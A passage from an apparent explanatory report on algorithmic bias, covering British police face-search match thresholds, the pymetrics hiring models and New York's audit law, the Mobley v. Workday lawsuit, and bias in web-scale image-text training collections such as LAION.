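The argument is more convincing for ignoring race than for levelling down. If the platform had corrected its model, a black applicant could have paid more than a white applicant with an identical financial record. Someone can object to that without showing that ignoring race makes anyone richer. But under the same principle, women would keep paying more than their risk justifies, so anyone who wants the law to allow gender in credit models but forbid race needs another reason for the distinction.

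### Less discriminatory models

Lenders can also reduce disparities while keeping the model blind to group membership. Equally accurate models can approve different people, so a lender can train many and choose the one with the smallest gap between groups. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that under US law, a lender can defend a model that puts a protected group at a disadvantage by showing that it predicts default. The claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the lender equally well with less disparity.

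It is unclear whether the lender or the claimant has to look for a less discriminatory model. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), a claimant who argues that the lender should have used another model must show that one exists. But in 1995 the regulator of federal credit unions told lenders they would have to prove there was none. Courts and regulators have also differed on whether the alternative must be "equally effective" or only "approximately" so. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports that lenders' practices vary and that practitioners want clearer guidance.

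Lenders have published little about how these searches affect borrowers. To show that a search had helped anyone, a lender would need to publish each group's approval and default rates before and after the resulting change. Lenders also have less reason to search while the federal government retreats from enforcing the law on unintended discrimination.

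## British police face searches: raising and lowering the match threshold

British police set a threshold to choose which photographs a face search returns, much as lenders set one to choose who gets a loan. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that their searches were biased and raised the threshold. They lowered it again the following month, although their own documents said that raising it had greatly reduced the bias.

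### How a face search returns candidates

An officer uploads a picture of an unknown person (the *probe image*), often a still from CCTV or a phone. The software turns the face into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for stored photographs and gives each comparison a similarity score. It returns the photographs that score above the threshold, best match first. The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, including some of people released without charge.

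A search may miss the person in the probe image even if the database contains their photograph. If the database has no photograph of them, any photograph the search returns is a false positive, and the person in it may become a suspect.

The same threshold can produce different false positive rates for different groups, because pairs of strangers from some groups get higher similarity scores. A briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science office, links such bias to training data that lacks diversity. Software trained on few black women's faces, for example, may be poor at telling black women apart. Even small differences in these rates can matter in a large database, because each search makes many comparisons. If 3.5 in every million comparisons between different black women score above the threshold, searching for one black woman among 30,000 photographs of other black women has about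 a 10% chance of producing at least one false match.

Raising the threshold reduces false positives for everyone, but it can increase the ratio between groups' false positive rates. Suppose match scores for photos of different people follow a bell curve in each of two groups, with the same spread, but one group's average is half a standard deviation higher. With a threshold one standard deviation above the lower average, 16% of these comparisons in the lower-scoring group and 31% in the higher-scoring group are false matches. At three standard deviations, the figures are 0.13% and 0.62%. The gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to half a point, but the ratio grows from about 2 to nearly 5.

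### The test of the police software

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned a test of the database's software, from the company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory photographed 401 volunteers (actors, extras and teenage police cadets), according to its report *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It searched for them among about 180,000 London custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, black and white men and women. It ran 3,513 searches when the database contained a photograph of the volunteer and 3,914 when it did not.

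| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Raising the match threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 cut the gap between the false match rates for black and white subjects from 39 percentage points to 5.5, while the ratio between the rates rose from about 4 to nearly 140. The higher ratio is very uncertain because the white rate of 0.04% probably reflects a single false match, but chance can't plausibly explain the 5.5-point gap.

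At a threshold of 0.80, the average for black subjects combines very different rates for women (9.9%) and men (0.4%). The rate also varied by age, at 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

At a threshold of 0.90 the false positives disappeared, but the software began to miss matches more often for some groups than for others. It found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the black volunteers. A missed match rarely harms the person in the picture, though it may let down the victim of a crime.

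These rates don't transfer directly to police work. The volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, and the police database is about a hundred times larger than the one tested, so more strangers will score above any given threshold. Who the police search for also affects who is wrongly suggested. When the laboratory weighted its searches to match arrest figures, with a threshold of 0.70, Asian men made up 7% of the arrests but 27% of the wrong top candidates, while white men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the wrong top candidates.

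### A month at the higher threshold

The Home Office received draft findings of possible bias in March 2024, according to the policing minister's parliamentary answer, *Police* (Jones, 2026). Police chiefs learned of the problem that September. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, according to internal council documents reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey). The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave "results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the change.

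The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. However, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test states that the police setting finds over 99% of true matches. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower found that many. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, cites inspectors' figures showing that 74% of the 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. Police are clearly not using the setting at which only 14% of searches returned one.

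Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable responsible for the database, defended the reversal as the best way to protect the public from dangerous people, DESIblitz reports. She said that the council had reissued training and guidance, and that existing safeguards protected people from the bias. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of London police's use of face recognition, called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He added that false matches waste police time.

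The 56% and 14% figures count searches that returned anyone, right or wrong, so they can't settle either side's case. On the laboratory's photographs, raising the threshold all the way from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only 8% of true matches. If police images behaved the same way, at most about 15 of the original 56 searches in every hundred had found the right person, and at least 41 had returned only wrong people. But CCTV stills are often blurred or taken from an angle, which lowers the scores of true matches too, so the forces may have lost many good leads. The police could have found out by following up a sample of the lost leads and counting how many were right.

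The police could also have tried a threshold in between, such as 0.85. In laboratory tests, the software still found 97.4% of true matches at that setting, and the false positive rate for black women was 1.2%. Another option would be to set a separate threshold for each group. With 0.85 for black women and 0.75 for white men, the false positive rates would be 1.2% and 1.6%, and the software would find at least 98% of true matches in both groups. But someone would have to judge the race and sex of every unknown suspect from a picture, and many people would object to police using a different standard for each race.

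### Whether officers catch the false matches

The forces' argument relies on human review. A trained operator checks the candidates, an investigating officer checks them again, and officers are supposed to look for other evidence before acting. According to the documents Wilding and Boffey saw, no force had reported a wrongful arrest from a search of the national database by November 2025.

That same month, South Wales Police paid damages to a black man officers had wrongly arrested after he came 32nd in a list of suggested matches. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) also describes the arrest in January 2026 of Alvi Choudhury, a British Asian software engineer. Police suspected him of a burglary more than 100 miles away, in a town he had never visited, and held him in a cell for ten hours. When he asked the officers whether the suspect's picture looked anything like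 him, they laughed at how different the two looked.

Thames Valley Police admitted that bias in the software might have led to Choudhury's arrest. Officers had assessed the pictures themselves, and although this check did not prevent the arrest, the force cited it in concluding that the arrest was not racial profiling.

A November 2026 report by His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces, found that the software used for these searches was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead, and some made too few further enquiries before acting on one. In a small number of cases, relying too heavily on the results led to inappropriate action. Some users also uploaded pictures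 that were blurred or showed several faces.

The government had asked the inspectorate to look at whether the bias had affected anyone. This is hard to establish. Choudhury learned only after he complained that software had flagged him, and CaraComp reports that police don't always record their searches. The low number of known wrongful arrests is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards work.

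### The replacement software

The Home Office has bought new software from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and nearly the same database. Idemia's software scores matches on a different scale. The highest-scoring false match got 3,051 and the lowest-scoring true match got 3,981, so any threshold between the two returned every true match and no false ones, for every group.

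Differences appeared outside that range. The table compares the two products at settings with roughly similar overall false positive rates.

| Software and threshold | All | White | Black | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.80 | 2.7% | 0.04% | 5.5% | 5.5 points | about 140 |
| Idemia, 2,212 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 0.9 points | 1.6 |
| Cognitec, 0.75 | 13.1% | 2.4% | 23.7% | 21.3 points | 9.9 |
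| Idemia, 1,860 | 10.0% | 7.8% | 11.9% | 4.1 points | 1.5 |

Replacing Cognitec's software with Idemia's narrowed both the gap and the ratio between groups' false positive rates, whereas raising Cognitec's threshold had narrowed only the gap. At these settings, part of the narrowing came from more false positives for white people. Police don't have to accept this increase, because a higher Idemia threshold removed false positives for everyone without missing a true match.

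The range of thresholds that worked perfectly in the test may not work as well in real use. In a database of 19 million photographs, the closest stranger will probably score higher than 3,051, and a true match from a poor CCTV still may score below 3,981. If the scores of strangers and true matches overlap, police will again have to choose between false positives and missed suspects. The test also had limited power to detect differences between groups. At a threshold of 2,010, black women had a false positive rate of 9.1%, against 3.8% for white men and 3.2% for white women, but the differences between the ethnic and gender groups were not statistically significant. When London's police cited another laboratory test in 2023 as evidence that their live cameras were free of bias, Fussey similarly objected that there was too little data to support the claim.

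The new software was due to enter service in 2026, but on 4 November 2026 the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) said forces would be able to roll it out "from next year". It also called the software "without bias", which is a stronger claim than the laboratory's finding of equal performance at certain settings on one set of photographs.

### Lower error and the ratio between groups

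In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A 2019 follow-up audit by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had released new versions that reduced errors for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, though each program still did worst on that group. Naming the companies publicly probably helped, since two companies left out of the first audit still had high error rates for darker-skinned women.

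Classifying a face as male or female is a different task from identifying someone. The main evidence on identification comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests many companies' software. In 2019 it found that when software compared two photographs, its false positive rate often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100.

Greater accuracy has not eliminated large differences in false positive rates between groups, even where it has reduced errors in every group. According to a Federation of American Scientists article cited by CaraComp, the system that performed best as of March 2025 produced false positives 358 times as often for women from West Africa older than 65 as for men from Eastern Europe between 35 and 50. This ratio is for two narrow groups, so it isn't directly comparable with the ratios for black and white people in the British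 tests. It also doesn't show how many people the software wrongly matched, because 358 times a tiny rate can still be a low rate.

People in a police database have reason to care about both the absolute rate, which affects how likely an innocent person is to come under suspicion, and the ratio, which affects how unevenly that risk falls. When police chiefs raised the threshold in 2024, they hindered investigations but reduced the risk for every group, so this was not levelling down among the people in the database.

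### Who controls the setting

The government's proposals of November 2026 would require independent testing of police technology for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog would monitor compliance and enforce standards, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), and could seek a court injunction against forces that broke the rules. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he asked who would judge whether each use of the technology was effective and acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources.

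A testing requirement alone would not have prevented the reversal in 2024, because police chiefs already had the results of an independent test. Outside scrutiny might have prevented it, but the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias only in late November 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police (ICO, *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025).

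The same dispute could recur with the new software. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that the initial settings will draw on the laboratory's evidence, but that police can consider changing them nationally "as a matter of operational policy". The November announcement sets no rule on thresholds and does not require police to publish the ones they use.

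## Hiring tests: debiased models, bias audits and the law

British police chiefs knew how biased their face searches were, but they had no rule for how much bias was too much. American employers have had a rule of thumb for hiring tests since 1978. Under federal guidelines, a test with an impact ratio below 0.8 may have *adverse impact*, which can lead to an investigation. The software company pymetrics designed its hiring models to meet this standard, and independent researchers later checked them on millions of real applications.

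### How pymetrics chose whom to recommend

Employers that used pymetrics sent applicants to its website to play 12 or 16 short games. The games measured traits such as processing speed, planning ability, trust and willingness to take risks, and software turned each person's play into a long list of features.

For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role from random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5, turning down 42% of applications on average. Since the average position attracted 2,404 applications, an employer was unlikely to look at anyone the software had not recommended.

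This training data labeled people by whether they already had the job, a proxy for being good at it. If a company had mostly hired white people for a role, the model could learn whatever distinguished their play from everyone else's, even though the games recorded nothing about race. People who would have done the job well but were never hired could appear only as negative examples.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that pymetrics aimed to debias every model before release. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Training with such a constraint produces a model that matches current employees less closely when a closer match would push a group's selection rate too low.

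### Passing overall and failing job by job

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Overall, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from black people. The rate for black people was 0.90 times the rate for white people, which passes the 0.8 test. Pymetrics' own researchers had reported a similar result.

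But the federal guidelines apply to each job separately, and the test has two parts. The impact ratio must be below 0.8, and the gap must also be too large to put down to chance. To check the second part, the researchers calculated

z = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √( *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) )

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the absolute value of *z* is at least 1.96, chance alone would produce a gap that large no more than about 5% of the time.

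An invented example with two positions shows how combining jobs can hide a failure.

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 280 of 400 (70%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.86 |
| Finance | 80 of 200 (40%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both together | 360 of 600 (60%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 1.00 |

The finance position fails both parts of the test, with a ratio of 0.67 and a *z* of 4.6, but the combined figures show no gap. With a tenth as many applicants, the finance ratio would still be 0.67, but *z* would be 1.5, so the position would pass.

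Combining jobs can even hide a gap when every job favours the same group. Suppose a hiring test recommends 80% of white applicants and 60% of black applicants for one position, and 40% and 30% for a more selective one. The ratio of the black rate to the white rate is 0.75 for both positions. If 80% of black applicants but only half of white applicants apply to the less selective position, the combined rates are 54% for black applicants and 60% for white applicants. Their ratio is 0.90, the same as in the pymetrics data.

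When Bommasani and colleagues tested positions one at a time, 136 of the 772 with enough data on black applicants failed. Some of hundreds of positions will fail by chance, so the researchers applied a correction that keeps the expected share of false alarms among the failures to 5% or less. That left 82 positions, or 10.6%, of which about four might be false alarms. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed, and for white or Hispanic applicants, fewer than 1% did.

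About 26% of all applications from black people went to positions with adverse impact against them. If black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward, or about 7% of all applications from black people. Adverse impact occurred in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions but only 3.1% of sales positions.

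Few positions showed adverse impact against women as a whole. But when the researchers divided applicants by both race and sex, 44% of black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against black women. Part of this increase probably comes from the method. The test compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, which tends to be higher when applicants are divided into many small groups than into a few large ones.

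### Whether the debiasing helped

Nobody knows how these applicants would have fared without the debiasing, because the researchers had no undebiased versions of the models to compare. The debiasing might have prevented hundreds of failures or hardly any. The data also can't show whether it worked by recommending more black applicants or by recommending fewer white ones, which would be levelling down.

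Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the study's authors, says the tools "increase racial bias". The study has no baseline for that claim, such as human recruiters screening the same applicants. The nearest substitute is an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies and found discrimination against distinctively black names in 7% of positions. The 7% isn't comparable with the 10.6%, because the experiment varied the names on otherwise similar applications, while pymetrics assessed real people who may have differed in other ways.

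It is also unclear why debiased models failed. One plausible reason is that applicants for a particular job differed from the people pymetrics used to tune the model, much as Amsterdam's welfare applicants differed from the people in the city's training data. A model that barely passes the 0.8 test on one set of people can easily fail it on another.

About 60% of applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues could not count these applicants or analyse positions where too few people had answered, so they think their figures understate the total adverse impact. They also had no data on how good the applicants were, how well the models predicted performance, or whom the employers finally hired. Adverse impact is not illegal in itself. Employers can use much the same defence as lenders, and the researchers could not tell whether pymetrics could have built equally useful models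 with less disparity.

### When one vendor serves many employers

An applicant rejected by one employer using pymetrics had less reason than usual to expect a different result from the next one that used it. The company reused each person's game results for 330 days, so someone who played badly was assessed on the same features in every pymetrics application during that time. In addition, 42 models served more than one employer, and an applicant assessed twice by the same model would get the same score. This happened to few applicants, so most repeated rejections came from different models that gave similar weight to the same features.

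To measure repeated rejection, Bommasani and colleagues compared how often people who applied to several positions were rejected from all of them with how often this would happen if a different, randomly chosen person applied to each position. The two rates would be equal if a person's results were unrelated to each other. In the pymetrics data, the rate was higher for real applicants, however many positions they applied to. Among those who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected by all four, and among those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected by all ten.

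As a rough comparison, if ten unrelated decisions each rejected 42% of applicants, about 0.02% of people would be rejected all ten times. If each rejected 60%, the figure would be 0.6%. But only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% represents about 21 people, and 84% of applicants applied just once.

The researchers also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through nearly all its models, which no study of human recruiters could do. Each of the 939 people with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 of the 495 models. Because people don't apply for every job, the researchers then simulated applications only to positions that shared applicants with the ones each person had actually chosen. It took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected for every one below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been unrelated.

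Employers may reject the same people because they share a vendor, but also because some applicants really are better suited to most jobs. Bommasani and colleagues address this with data from Kline's experiment, in which applicants were rejected by every employer about as often as they would be if the employers' decisions were unrelated. But Kline and colleagues had designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, which removed most of the differences that would make employers agree. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the repeated rejection at pymetrics came from the shared vendor and how much from real differences between applicants.

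### The case against blaming shared algorithms

Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers an *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with farmers who all plant the same crop. Kathleen Creel, who also worked on the pymetrics study, argues that such a monoculture unfairly shuts some people out of opportunities. She thinks those people could reasonably reject it if an alternative that burdens firms little, such as adding some randomness to each firm's screening, would exclude fewer of them.

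Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates. If both use the same ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up, whom the first had rejected. One candidate is left without a job, and the same is true if the firms use different rankings. If all rankings are equally likely, each candidate has a one in three chance of being left without a job either way.

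Creel's argument is about an earlier stage, when software decides whose application a human will read. At this stage pymetrics used a fixed threshold, so if each employer had its own independent test, more people would probably pass at least one. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this would help them much unless it also changed who got hired. They concede that an interview is useful practice and that getting through might give someone confidence.

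A shared algorithm could still exclude a whole group. If every available algorithm ranked some group last, then whichever one employers shared, the group it ranked last would be the first to go without jobs. A mixture of algorithms might give some of that group's members a chance. But if no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't exclude an entire group, while a mixture still could through an unlucky combination of rankings. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that neither arrangement is clearly riskier. They give more weight to the objection that a single algorithm wastes information, because using several different ones can correct individual algorithms' mistakes and lead employers to try unfamiliar kinds of candidates.

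Their argument about the number of jobs is convincing, but it leaves out how long people stay unemployed. Ten rejections probably do more harm when they all fall on one person than when they are spread across ten, since long unemployment uses up savings, damages health and can make employers less likely to offer an interview. If a shared algorithm does cause the same people to be rejected repeatedly, it could do harm without raising the number of people unemployed.

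Hedden and Raghavan point out that a shared algorithm also makes bias easier to find. Bommasani and colleagues could study 156 employers at once only because they all used the same vendor.

### New York City's audit law

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, the first law in the world to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. It applies when an employer uses software to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out three duties:

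- An independent auditor must calculate selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity every year.
- The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website.
- It must tell candidates in the city that it uses the software and what the software assesses, and that they can request an alternative process or an accommodation.

Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. None of the three duties requires the software to pass the 0.8 test, so an employer can publish a failing result and still comply.

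The audits can also miss bias. The city's guidance lets a vendor give the auditor combined data from many employers, and its worked example appears to merge all the positions. With the positions merged, pymetrics would have passed with a ratio of 0.90, even though 82 positions failed. Audits under Local Law 144 also don't check for age bias. A tutoring company settled a federal lawsuit that accused it of using software to reject women over 55 and men over 60, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*.

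Few employers seem to have published audit reports. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found reports from only 18. This doesn't prove that the other 373 broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies. Under the city's rules, the law covers software only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. A company that says its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide that it needs no audit, and outsiders can't easily check that claim.

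In December 2025, New York's state comptroller called the first two years of enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer protection agency relied on complaints to find violations, but when the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the agency. The agency had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The agency agreed to most of the comptroller's recommended changes, including interviews and demonstrations of the software where appropriate.

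Both investigations examined whether employers and the agency followed the law. Neither compared whom employers selected before and after the law took effect, so they don't show whether it reduced bias. To test that, a study would need selection rates for each position from before July 2023 and would have to include employers who published no audit. Publicity probably helped when researchers named three companies whose face classifiers did badly on darker-skinned women, but those companies couldn't opt out of the audit.

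### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and was turned down every time, sometimes within hours. His CV lists Morehouse College, a historically black college, which could have revealed his race. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1340, Dayton, 2026) reports that he and the other plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its software on employers' existing workforces, as pymetrics did. Workday denies this.

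The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the case continue under the theory of *disparate impact*, which holds that a practice can be unlawful because of its effects. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed people over 40 to join an age discrimination claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have. In June 2026 she ruled that California's anti-discrimination law can cover applicants outside California, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters in the state. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities by using proxies such as gaps in employment.

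In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of much larger groups, which Workday says would include millions of applicants. The company opposed this on 10 November and also asked the judge to break up the age group. Workday says that its customers make the hiring decisions, that each configures the software differently, and that there is no evidence the software ever scored most people in the age group (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet ruled on whether the software is biased.

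One of Workday's arguments relies on a comparison that is not a useful test of whether the disputed features affect applicants' chances. The plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on the features and from nearly 500 that had not. But people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly have rejections to report, whatever software the employers used. A better comparison would cover all applicants, including those who were hired.

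The pymetrics findings could help either side in a case like this. They show that measuring bias job by job can reveal adverse impact from a vendor's models that its overall figures miss. But the impact appeared in only some positions, which supports the argument that a court has to look at each job separately, and that may make it harder for applicants to sue as one group.

### Incentives to look for bias

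If Workday loses, other vendors will have a stronger reason to test their products, since they could no longer count on employers alone being held liable. But a test that finds bias can become evidence against the company that ran it. DLA Piper suggests employers consider having outside lawyers conduct a "privileged review" of their audits. Legal confidentiality would normally keep such a review out of court. The review might lead an employer to fix its software, but applicants and researchers would not learn what it found.

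Missing data can also protect a company. Workday points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday handed over contains no ages. An employer or vendor that never records a trait makes bias harder to prove, but it also loses the chance to prove its software is fair.

The federal government has reduced the pressure to test hiring tools for bias. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC had supported Mobley, citing guidance on hiring algorithms that it later deleted. The agency has proposed withdrawing its older guidance on unintended discrimination as well.

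The order did not change the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so applicants can still bring their own disparate-impact claims over race or sex. Their right to bring such claims over age is less certain. Workday has argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't allow them for job applicants, and two federal appeals courts have agreed with that reading, HR Dive reports. Private lawsuits are a weak substitute for government enforcement because many applicants never learn that software assessed them.

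Some states and cities have moved in the opposite direction. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes growing state and local oversight. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but postponed it the following year. The original version required employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and presumed that they had done so if they met duties such as assessing their systems every year. That would reward testing more directly than New York's law does, because an employer with a record of assessments would be easier to defend.

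Independent research depends even more on companies' goodwill. pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues its data voluntarily, under an agreement that let it remove confidential information but not block the findings. The researchers worry that their results will make other vendors less willing to share data, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access.

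## Web-scale training data: what growth and filtering do to bias

pymetrics could train a hiring model on as few as 50 employees and a comparison group. The models behind chatbots and image generators learn from billions of web pages, far more than their developers could ever read. Developers instead write rules for what to collect and what to discard. These rules affect how often each group appears in the data and in what company.

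### How developers build the collections

Most large collections start with Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has copied hundreds of billions of web pages since 2008. C4, a widely used text collection, comes from its April 2019 crawl and covers nearly 16 million websites, while the newer Dolma covers 45 million (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, *Consent in Crisis*, 2024). Developers remove duplicates and then filter out text they consider poor or harmful. C4's developers used lists of banned websites and toxic words. For the more recent FineWeb-Edu, developers had a language model score half a million passages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a simpler model to imitate the scores, and kept only passages that scored at least 3 (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, 2025).

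Image collections pair each picture with its alt text, the short description a web page supplies for people who can't see the picture. The LAION collections, which developers have used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion, include a pair only if an older model called CLIP rates the picture and the text as a close enough match.

If an image collection grows tenfold and the rules for selecting images stay the same, it has ten times as many pictures of every group, in the same proportions. The added pictures help a model that was trained on too few examples of a group, but they don't weaken a stereotype found throughout the collection.

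In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the apparent gender and race of nearly 200 million people in one of these collections. The software labeled about 42% male and 35% female. It labeled about 28% white, roughly four times the share labeled black, the next largest group. It could not assign a race to more than half. In pictures whose captions contained a crime-related word, the share of people labeled Middle Eastern was three times its usual level and the share labeled black was 1.5 times, while the share labeled white was 22% lower than usual.

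Models pick up many of these pairings. Girrbach and colleagues took more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor", and compared the share of women in the pictures matching each word with how strongly trained models linked the word to women. The pairings in the data predicted 60% to 70% of the variation in the models' gender bias. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white.

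### Hateful captions in a small and a large collection

LAION-400M has about 400 million image-text pairs, and the later LAION-2B has about 2.3 billion. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger. They ran these through a program that detects misogyny and racism, and counted the captions it rated more than 50% likely to be hateful, targeted or aggressive.

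The share of such captions rose from 0.298% to 0.344%, a relative increase of about 15%. The paper's more cautious figure of "nearly 12%" compares the highest plausible rate for the small collection with the lowest plausible rate for the large one. By either measure the rate rose modestly, but the number of hateful captions grew from about 1.2 million to 8 million, mainly because the whole collection grew.

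The rate may have risen because of how LAION grew rather than because of its size. Its makers had lowered the minimum CLIP score from 0.30 to 0.28, which let in images and captions that matched less closely. Birhane and colleagues suggested this as one explanation, and thought the makers might also have drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl. If the lower minimum was the cause, a dataset of the same size built with the old minimum would not have had a higher rate.

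LAION's own safety labels caught only some of these captions, because the software that assigns the labels checks only the images. About 0.24% of the images it rated as safe had a caption that was probably hateful.

### How the trained models labelled faces

Birhane's group also examined how the two collections affected models. An early version of the work, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), reported that the larger collection doubled a model's tendency to match black women's faces with the word "criminal" and quintupled it for black men's faces. The later *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) found that whether the larger collection raised or lowered this tendency depended on the size of the model.

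The 2024 experiment used 597 photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender. They all had neutral expressions and wore identical grey T-shirts. For each photograph, a model assigned probabilities to eight captions, adding up to 100%. One caption was "a photo of a human being", and the other seven replaced "human being" with an animal, each of three apes, a thief, a criminal or a suspicious person. The table shows how the probability of "criminal" changed when the training data grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs.

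| Faces | Smaller models (about 150 million parameters) | Larger model (428 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | −20% | +65% |
| Latino men | −47% | +69% |
| Average of all faces | −33% | +37.5% |

Every model was more likely to match black and Latino faces with "criminal" than white and Asian faces. One of the smaller models, trained on the smaller collection, gave the label a probability of 66% for black faces, 52% for Latino faces, 37% for white faces and 24% for Asian faces.

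The finding that more data makes larger models worse comes from a single model design. The researchers tested 14 models, but only three designs had versions trained on both collections, and only one of those was the larger kind. The versions also differed in training time and other settings. The researchers warned that different captions or a different choice of models could easily reverse the results. The test also made each model choose from a list with only one harmless option, so it is a better measure of which insult a model ranks highest than of how often the model would produce one unprompted.

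### Why more data helped in another test

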